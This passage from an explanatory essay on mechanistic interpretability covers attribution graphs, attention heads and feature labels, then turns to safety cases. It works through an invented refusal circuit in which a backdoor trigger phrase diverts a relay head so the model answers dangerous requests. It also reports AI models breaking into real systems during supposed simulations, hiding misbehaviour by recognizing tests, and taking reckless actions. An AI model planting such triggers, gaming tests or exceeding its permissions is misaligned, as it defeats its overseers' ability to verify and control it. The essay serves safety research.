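| Yip and colleagues' network, absolute-value part of ReLU only | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The discrepancy comes from a weaker, secondary frequency in each neuron's input, which is almost always twice the main one. A neuron that works mainly at frequency 12, for example, also responds weakly at frequency 24. This adds to the logits a term proportional to

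−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the new term raises the correct logit exactly where the pizza term vanishes. When a and b are equal, the new term lowers the correct logit a little, but the pizza term is strongest there. If the correction is a quarter as strong as the pizza term, the factor multiplying cos(w(a + b − c)) varies between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1. Because the logits depend less on a − b, they look more like those of a clock.

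The last row of the table fits this explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and at the main frequency the x/2 parts of the neurons cancel, so the pizza term comes entirely from the absolute values. The correction comes through the x/2 parts, and without them the pizza formula fits almost perfectly.

Researchers could have discovered this correction without opening the layer, by comparing the two formulas with the complete network's logits. Zhong and colleagues had even found the correction, as extra circles in the embedding at twice the main frequencies. They called these "accompanying pizzas", understood that they help with opposite pairs, and gave a formula for their effect that matches the term above. But they concluded that the extra circles matter little to the final predictions, because removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Accuracy depends only on which logit is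 highest, so it can stay almost the same even when the logits' values change a lot. A summary tested against all the logits of the intact network would probably have included the correction.

Opening the layer showed how the same neurons produce both terms. It also lets us predict the effects of changing the mechanism, which a description of the layer's output can't do. If the pizza term depends only on absolute values, replacing ReLU(x) with |x| after training should leave the answers intact, while replacing it with x should ruin them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a similar network with p = 23 and 512 neurons. With |x| or x², accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

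He et al. also found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in their network. For an idealized version that uses x² and weights every frequency equally, they proved that the logits peak at the correct sum, with two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8, the highest logit would be at 11, with smaller peaks at 6 and 16.

### Whether the clock exists

Later research has cast doubt on whether any of these networks use the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared what reaches the MLP neurons in networks with ordinary attention and in networks with fixed attention. The clock algorithm requires attention to produce points on a circle, at the full angle w(a + b). In both kinds of network, including a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, they instead found the filled disc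 of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. They concluded from hundreds of trained networks that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, the clock formula describes the logits well but the clock algorithm is the wrong mechanism, and the two again share a name. Networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention may still differ in other ways. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly small changes to the vectors for a and b affect the logits. The similarity was 99% in their network with fixed attention but only 33% in the one with ordinary attention. Yip and colleagues analyzed only networks with fixed attention, so their work doesn't establish that the integral explains the layer that Nanda and colleagues first summarized, although the shared disc makes this more plausible.

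*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) avoids choosing between the two algorithms by describing the networks more abstractly. It compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 90. Each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the right one. This description covers both algorithms and networks with up to four layers, and it correctly predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of p. But it does not explain how a particular layer doubles an angle.

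The older account remains in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds on the network that Nanda and colleagues studied and describes its clock mechanism as "reverse-engineered in detail". Other recent work is more theoretical. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from similar waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. The proof supports the idea that the neurons' errors cancel, but it guarantees nothing about a particular network with 512 neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead addresses why training on this task produces waves.

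Large language models may do modular addition differently from small networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. Like the small networks, the model represents numbers as waves, but it first computes an ordinary base-10 sum and then converts the result to the right cycle, such as 7 days or 12 months. Someone generalizing from the small networks would have expected it to add around the cycle in a single step.

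## Attention patterns and feature labels in large language models

The modular-addition layer had only 512 neurons, and nearly all had the same kind of function. A neuron in a large language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually regroup the model's activity into features before trying to explain it. Each feature is active on few inputs and ideally has one recognizable meaning. These explanations still tend to take attention patterns as given and to describe most features only by a short label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

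### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another while a model processes a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used five steps to build such graphs for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of up to 30 million features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalizes activity, so few features are active at once.
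2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers. The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.
3. For one prompt, they subtract the transcoder's version of each MLP output from the real one and add the difference back as an error term.
4. They freeze every attention pattern at the values observed when the original model read that prompt. (They do the same with normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream.)
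5. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the least influential ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained.

Freezing the attention patterns makes the last step simple. Each head then just copies vectors in fixed proportions, so the contributions add up:

input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of a(s) · w(s, t)

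Here a(s) is the activity of node s, and w(s, t) is a weight that stays constant for this prompt. The nodes include features, prompt tokens and error terms.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

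### How often the method works

With the error terms and frozen attention, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms are set to make the two models match. Without the error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. For Haiku, the largest transcoder used an average of 235 features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

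Changing a feature and measuring the effects is a better test of mechanism. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

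Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with scrambled capital letters. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no incoming connections in the graph.

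### The step that frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues write that a graph with frozen attention shows what information a head moved, but "not why the model moved that information". In one example, the user asks when World War II ended and offers three answers: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, features on the token "B" in the list of options promote "B" in the answer.

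That is true but barely explains the choice. All three letters were in the prompt, and the model could have copied any of them. It chose "B" because certain heads attended to that option and not the others. The method takes this attention pattern as given, which makes it part of the framework in Strevens's terms. This is reasonable if we ask how "B" reached the output given that pattern, but not if we ask why the model answered "B" rather than "C".

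In the usual checks, which suppress or amplify features, Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed. If a feature affects the answer mainly by changing where an attention head attends, these checks will miss most of its effect.

### Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath and colleagues published a way to open this part. They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features. Suppose the query position (the one that attends) contains features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key position (the one it might attend to) contains features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Multiplying out the attention score gives

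score = sum over i and j of aᵢ bⱼ · fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same formula to separate aᵢ and bⱼ, which depend on the prompt, from the part that the weights fix in advance. With 200 active features at each position, one score in one head has 40,000 terms, so researchers look at the largest.

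In the multiple-choice example, the most important heads matched features for "correct answer" on the key side with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question on the query side. They also generally tended to attend to correct answers, whatever the query. Suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. The researchers had opened the attention pattern, but error terms obscured the inputs from earlier tokens, so they could not work out how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, and that part remained unopened.

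In another example, most of the computation lies in where the attention heads attend, which a frozen attention pattern leaves unexplained. Haiku answers yes when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Much the same information about bananas flows through both sets of heads, and the difference is in which set carries it. The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the one in the question. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no.

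The method explains attention scores but not attention itself, because softmax makes the attention a position gets depend on the scores of other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can break down those scores in the same way, but they have no automatic way to find which of the other positions matter.

### Attention heads in 2026

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues re-examined the head that selects answers, this time on ordinary text. None of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In several, when the model is about to produce something that matches content it has marked as relevant, the head attends to that content. For example, it picks out the sentiment of a text that the model has to classify. The researchers suspect that this is a single behavior, but do not have a description precise enough to test.

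They also say that nobody yet knows how to break an attention layer into simple units, as transcoders imperfectly do for MLP layers. Several existing methods divide what heads write into simple directions but leave the QK side complicated. A transcoder feature responds to one direction in its input, while a head compares two positions along many directions at once. Some heads also do several unrelated jobs, and some jobs may be spread across heads.

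Other researchers have tried to make the QK side easier to describe without changing the trained model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small groups of directions in which matching queries and keys produce high scores, and finds some that correspond to categories of meaning. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) expresses a head's computation as weighted rules, such as "if a appeared earlier and the current token is b, make this output more likely".

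*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that it attends to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. To use them to explain the original, a researcher would have to show that both models work the same way.

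### Feature labels and how they fail

A feature label such as "Texas" is a behavioral summary. To produce one, researchers read passages where the feature is active, look at which tokens it promotes, and sometimes check which other features it connects to. A language model can also draft labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels "very rough interpretations".

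Intruder detection scores a feature by testing whether a language model can pick out the one passage that doesn't activate it from among several that do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses a version in which guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A high score means that the activating passages have something recognizable in common, but it doesn't show that a particular label correctly names what they share, or that later parts of the network use it.

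A feature's label can be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which makes the graphs readable but adds another judgment to check.

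Labels for heads can fail in the same way. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". From the examples, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The label was right for 987 of the 1,000 years, but the 13 exceptions are recent and probably common in modern text. Researchers had previously studied this head for its role in measuring line width, and that label was too narrow because the head also joins the pieces of long words.

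Researchers can test labels more thoroughly on addition, because they can run all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues had mistakenly thought that one feature responded whenever a sum ended in 5, after reading ordinary text where it was active. The full set of problems showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Those sums end in 5, but so does 12 + 13, where the feature should be inactive. The feature covers at most two of the ten ordered pairs of final digits that give a 5.

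They also tested such labels by intervening on Haiku as it solved 36 + 59, which it correctly answers with 95. The results only partly matched what the labels suggested.

| Suppressed feature | Model's answer | Answer if the other final digit were added to itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | 98 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 | 92 |

In both cases, the tens digit stayed the same and the final digit changed. The labels were therefore right about which part of the answer these features affect, but they did not reliably predict the new digit. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

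A summary can also pass both kinds of test on chosen sentences without clearly fitting ordinary text. Luger and colleagues found a head that seems to avoid linking a country with its own cities. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one is foreign. In 98% of these, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to the others. In a passage about Zambia, the head also attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". That word looks irrelevant, but an earlier head had written information about Zambia at its position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. Yet many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some were not about places.

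### Decomposing weights instead of activity

A transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP layers it imitates, so it may reach the same outputs by other means. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by splitting up the model's own weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + a small remainder

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), uses the same kind of piece. A separate network estimates which pieces matter at each token. Training aims to make few pieces matter and to keep the output unchanged when any combination of the others is partly or completely removed.

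The words "in any combination" rule out a trivial decomposition. One could invent a piece for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and call all the other pieces unimportant. The output would match perfectly with only the important piece running, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. Turning some of the other pieces back on would reveal this by ruining the output, so during training an optimizer searches for the most damaging combinations. This resembles the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues use in their proofs, but a search can miss the worst case and so provides no guarantee.

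The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 per token. In a result relevant to previous-token heads, one query piece and one key piece in the second layer are important at almost every token, whatever the text. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on how far apart they are. The weights of the two pieces match well after the small rotations for nearby tokens and poorly after larger ones. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other had little effect.

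This provides much of a how-actually explanation of a behavior that researchers usually only observe. It also suggests that the previous-token head was not quite the right unit, because the same two pieces produce the behavior in several heads of the layer, although one head shows it most strongly.

The decomposition is less successful as a complete account of the model. The last column below shows how far into its original training the model had the same loss.

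| Pieces that run | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Adding random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so together they still help the model. But a search for a damaging combination of them reached a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit noise in pieces that hardly matter in practice. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

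Weight decomposition therefore opens some attention patterns but leaves other parts unopened. Researchers still label the pieces mostly by the tokens that activate them, and the automatic labels for two query pieces omitted that they respond to tokens near the start of a text. The study has only preliminary results on how pieces interact inside the MLP layers' nonlinear functions. Its graphs, like those from transcoders, show how strongly one part influenced another but can't compute the model's output by themselves. A post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the published test used a model about half the size of GPT-2 small.

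### Whether to accept the gaps

Researchers who accept these gaps usually treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using the strongest connections in a graph as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it. They report that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the graph broadly in an hour or two, although checking that understanding takes longer.

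Their study of rhyme supports this argument. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They established this without explaining why any head attended to the line break. Several laboratories, writing together on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, compare such work to biology, where partial accounts of a complicated organism are normal and useful.

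The first reason not to rely on these hypotheses is how researchers check them. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The procedure also holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer automatically respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, like the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

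The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and recognizing a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Explaining why the model answers a question about him requires noticing that these features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin, but choosing that comparison requires already suspecting that familiarity matters.

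How much these gaps matter depends on the claim. The "Sacramento" experiment is good evidence that a route through "Texas" affects the answer to that prompt, and the frozen attention patterns do little to weaken that evidence. A claim that nothing else affects the answer would need much more evidence, because another route could run through any error term, inactive feature or unexplained attention pattern.

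## What a safety argument can claim from a partly opened circuit

Safety arguments often depend on claims of this stronger kind, for example that nothing in a model will override its refusal to help build a weapon. Developers increasingly present these arguments as safety cases, which use structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that safety cases have become more prominent in the policies of leading AI developers, but the paper's case study, on models that hide their aims, draws on sketches that are still theoretical. An invented example shows how a single unopened part affects such an argument.

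### A refusal circuit with one unopened head

Suppose researchers have traced a language model's refusals to three parts:

- A detector in the middle layers flags a dangerous request by writing a signal of strength 1 at one position in the conversation.
- A later attention head, the relay head, copies the signal to the position where the answer begins. If it puts 0.7 of its attention on the flagged position, 0.7 of the signal arrives.
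- A refusal layer makes the model refuse if the signal that arrives is at least 0.5.

The researchers have worked out the detector, the refusal layer and the relay head's OV part from the weights. They haven't opened the head's QK part, so they have only a behavioral summary of where the head attends: in English conversations of up to 2,000 tokens, it puts at least 0.6 of its attention on the flagged position. They checked this on 10,000 conversations and found no exceptions.

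They want to conclude that the model will refuse flagged requests in actual use. This follows from four premises:

1. The circuit contains everything that affects refusals on the domain.
2. The relay head obeys its summary throughout the domain.
3. The descriptions of the three parts together imply that the model refuses.
4. Conversations in actual use stay within the domain.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion covers only requests that the detector flags. Researchers still have to use examples to determine whether the detector flags every request that people would consider dangerous, because the weights don't define which requests those are.

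### Evidence for the premises

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is complete by ablating everything outside it, but in a safety argument this test can hide parts of the model that undermine the safe behavior. Suppose a head outside the circuit weakens the refusal signal whenever a conversation is framed as fiction. The ablation removes this head too, so the circuit refuses when the full model does not. A better test is to leave the outside parts running, feed them activations from many different conversations, and check that the refusal survives, though this covers only the conversations tried. The worry is realistic because GPT-2 small has heads that work against the rest of their circuit and others that take over when a head is ablated.

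By the 3/n rule, the 10,000 tests put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the relay head's failure rate for conversations from the same source. Showing that the head never fails would take a proof, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰⁰⁰ different conversations of 2,000 tokens, far too many to check.

Researchers can check on paper whether the descriptions imply a refusal, but they need precise numbers. The relay head's summary covers 0.6 of its attention. The other 0.4 may go anywhere, and the head could copy something from those positions that counteracts the signal. If v is the average value it copies from them, the refusal layer receives

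0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × v

which reaches 0.5 only if v is at least −0.25. The argument therefore also needs a limit on what the head copies from unflagged positions. An average of 0.6 wouldn't be enough, since the head could still ignore the flagged position in a third of conversations.

Some limits of the domain, such as a maximum conversation length, are easy to enforce. Length matters because softmax divides attention among more positions in a longer conversation. If the relay head adds 8.5 to the flagged position's score and leaves all other scores at 0, that position gets 0.71 of the attention in a conversation of 2,000 tokens but 0.496 in one of 5,000, which is just too little for a refusal. Someone with only the summary would have to suspect that length matters before testing it.

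Developers can also be wrong about where their models are running. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. An argument that the models were safe inside a simulation would not have covered these incidents.

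### Four conclusions of increasing strength

How much the unopened head matters depends on what the researchers want to conclude.

| Conclusion about flagged requests | What they must know about the relay head | What the summary adds to testing the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses at least 99% in ordinary use | That the summary usually holds | An explanation, and a way to see near misses |
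| It fails on fewer than one in a million | A far lower failure rate than 10,000 tests can show | Little, unless backup parts fail independently |
| It never fails on any conversation in the domain | A proved limit on its attention or its effect | A precise statement to try to prove |
| It contains no hidden mechanism, such as a backdoor | Everything the head can do | Almost nothing |

The summary is enough to support a claim of good average performance, but it is hardly necessary. The researchers could run the whole model on the same 10,000 conversations and count refusals. If it never fails, they get the same 0.03% upper limit on the failure rate without assuming anything about the circuit. With the summary, they can also see how close the model came to failing. If the relay head's attention once fell to 0.52, they would still count that conversation as an ordinary success, but they could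 see from the attention measurement that the margin had almost gone.

Testing the parts separately can give a weaker result for rare failures than testing them together. The three parts form a chain, so a failure in any of them can stop the refusal. If each part fails on up to 0.03% of conversations, the chain could fail on up to 0.09%.

The reverse holds if the model has two relay heads and either is enough. If each fails once in 1,000 conversations and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. About 3,000 tests of each head without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 figure, while supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing the whole model would take about three million. But if long conversations dilute the attention of both heads, they will tend to fail together, and the true rate could be one in 1,000. A bare summary doesn't describe what makes a head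 fail, so it gives no reason to assume independence.

A claim about every conversation in the domain requires a worst-case argument. Researchers could try to prove from the weights that the relay head's attention to the flagged position never falls below 0.6, much as Palumbo and colleagues proved a range for one token's attention in the 2-SAT network. Alternatively, they could leave the head unopened if the model would refuse even with the head's worst possible output. Suppose a second, fully understood route always delivers a signal of 0.9, and the relay head can subtract at most 0.3. The refusal layer then gets at least 0.6 wherever the relay head attends. The researchers could perhaps prove the limit of 0.3 without opening the QK part, because attention weights add up to one and normalization limits the size of the vectors a head can copy. Leaving the head unopened fails in the original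 circuit because the relay head is the only route, so in the worst case no signal arrives.

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behavior when a trigger appears. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the relay head gives a score of 12 to a certain three-token phrase. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens that includes the phrase, the flagged position gets only 0.03 of the attention and the model answers the request. Without the phrase, the head behaves as its summary describes. Even if the researchers had tested 10,000 conversations of random tokens, the chance that any contained the phrase would be about one in six million.

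A proof that the model refuses every flagged request in the domain would rule out this backdoor, but not one that works only in longer conversations or makes the model write insecure code. The claim that a model has no hidden mechanism covers everything the model might do, including whatever the relay head does that its summary omits.

### Free parameters

Yip and colleagues argue that explanations with unopened layers may be unsuitable for detecting anomalies or giving worst-case guarantees. An unopened MLP layer, they write, "leaves a lot of free parameters in the interpretation", meaning numbers that the explanation doesn't specify. They compare linear and nonlinear networks to show why MLP layers matter. Ten 100-by-100 matrices applied in sequence are equivalent to a single matrix with 10,000 entries. With a nonlinear function between them, all 100,000 entries can affect the result. An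 attacker therefore has many more ways to manipulate the network, and an explanation that leaves the MLP layers unopened excludes few of them.

The relay head has the same problem. Its QK weights may or may not respond to the trigger phrase, and both versions would match the summary on all 10,000 test conversations. An explanation that fits both versions gives no reason to believe that the model has the safe one.

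However, a summary with a stated tolerance does rule out some behavior. A monitor could measure the relay head's attention in every conversation and raise an alarm if it fell below 0.6. This would catch both the trigger phrase and the overlong conversation, even though nobody had opened the head. It would miss anything unusual that didn't change the attention, such as a change in what the head copies. For refusals, checking whether the model refused would be simpler, so this monitoring is more useful where a failure is hard to see in the output, such as a subtle flaw in code.

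Free parameters matter less when researchers can try every input, as they did with the modular-addition network. They can't try every input to a language model, and even after opening one of its parts, they would have only begun a proof.

### Whether interpretability has to give guarantees

Some people hope that interpretability will eventually support the strongest conclusions, such as that the refusal circuit will not fail on any input. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by trying them. He suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

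*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda used to see interpretability as a realistic path to such safeguards but no longer does. The argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers but not its internal processes. Nanda objects that this argument takes the flaws of behavioral tests seriously but assumes that interpretability has no equally deep ones. The post still supports using interpretability as one of several imperfect methods, preferably methods that fail in different ways. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Nanda added that nothing else is likely to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either.

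A commenter on the post suggested a way to avoid having to understand a whole model. Researchers who understood 99.9% of it could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. For the relay head, this would mean replacing its attention with a fixed rule that puts 0.6 on the flagged position. The summary would then be true by construction, and the trigger phrase could no longer divert the head's attention. But the model would lose whatever else the head did, and researchers would understand the rest of the network no better than before. Another commenter replied that published explanations account for more like 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address.

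Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully to working on specific safety problems and measuring the results. Nanda also writes that the field's practical successes so far came from very incomplete understanding.

One example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity that represents being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They could conclude that 0% was misleading without knowing how the model recognizes tests. But the rate in real use may not be 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested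 and may have had other effects.

Because people can read the labels, the team also expected detectors built from labeled features to work better than ordinary detectors on new kinds of input, but these detectors mostly did no better. This result is evidence against treating a readable label as a sign that a summary will hold outside the domain where researchers tested it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of full understanding. A safety method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, but someone who understands why it works can better predict which changes will break it. The calculation that the relay head fails in long conversations is one example. The post also argues that internal evidence can separate explanations that predict the same behavior, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. It concedes that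 every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests, but treats this as a way to measure progress. A commenter objected that answering even one question with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would change the answer.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes the opposing view, that interpretability should be judged only by whether it beats simpler methods. It argues that this standard would favor work that improves a score over work that produces understanding. The post also warns that tools that describe a model's activity in words can report thoughts the model never had.

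Neither side claims that current methods can exclude every failure or hidden mechanism. But if interpretability is to be one kind of evidence among several, it matters whether it can catch what the other kinds miss. A behavioral summary is weak in this respect. If researchers test the relay head and the whole model on the same 10,000 conversations, both tests will miss any trigger phrase that isn't in them. An analysis of the head's weights could still find the phrase.

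### What developers have claimed

Anthropic has published several documents that work much like safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It argues that the company's training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that an assessment found none, and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals. Anthropic doesn't consider any one of these claims sufficient. The report also claims that the model has limited ability to plan complex sabotage without showing its reasoning.

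Interpretability has a modest role in this argument. Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter by studying the model alone. Its researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation. They think it would probably have caught a dangerous goal active in many kinds of situations, but probably not one active only in situations they didn't study. Anthropic adds that backdoors planted through training data would be especially hard to catch, and assumes that some rare, undiscovered misbehavior may exist.

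An invented example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain hidden fault. If an investigation that would catch the fault 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the investigation would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 4.5%. To learn something about real detection rates, Anthropic trained models to misbehave and checked whether its auditors noticed. In one exercise, human investigators found the problem in a small model, which other researchers had trained so that the problem would be hard to discover. In another, an automated audit of behavior identified 7 of 10 planted quirks. Anthropic had not fully repeated these exercises on its most capable models.

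Anthropic also used interpretability to make its behavioral tests more realistic. It ran most of the tests its argument relies on both normally and with the model's activity changed in ways meant to stop it from recognizing a test. Similar results are some evidence that awareness of testing isn't distorting them, even though the mechanism behind that awareness remains unopened.

The report openly discloses the limits of the investigation, but by type of fault rather than by part of the network. Its interpretability section doesn't list the layers, heads or features that researchers examined, and refers readers to the system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Anthropic says in that card that it "experimented with" attribution graphs, labeled features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activity). Claims based on attribution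 graphs usually leave the attention patterns unopened.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of the report and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. But the report did not include the January 2026 cybersecurity incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not identify it until August, six months after the report. The incident is consistent with the report's assumption that undiscovered misbehavior might exist, and shows why the company could not safely have claimed more.

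Later system cards, such as the one Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, report findings from labeled features and similar tools. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card's methods, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from the later stages of training. The autoencoder produced features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". These features can reveal that something suspicious is active at that layer, but they do not show how earlier layers computed them, and they could miss a mechanism that leaves no clear trace there.

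In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Evidence from a few labeled features can support this, because the claim is that something is present rather than absent. But the evidence depends on the labels being accurate, and the card's opening summary gives no error rate for them.

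*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioral tests miss. It also warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

### What an honest summary has to disclose

Readers of a safety argument can judge an unopened part only if they know the claims in its summary and what depends on them. A full statement for the relay head might look like this.

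| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
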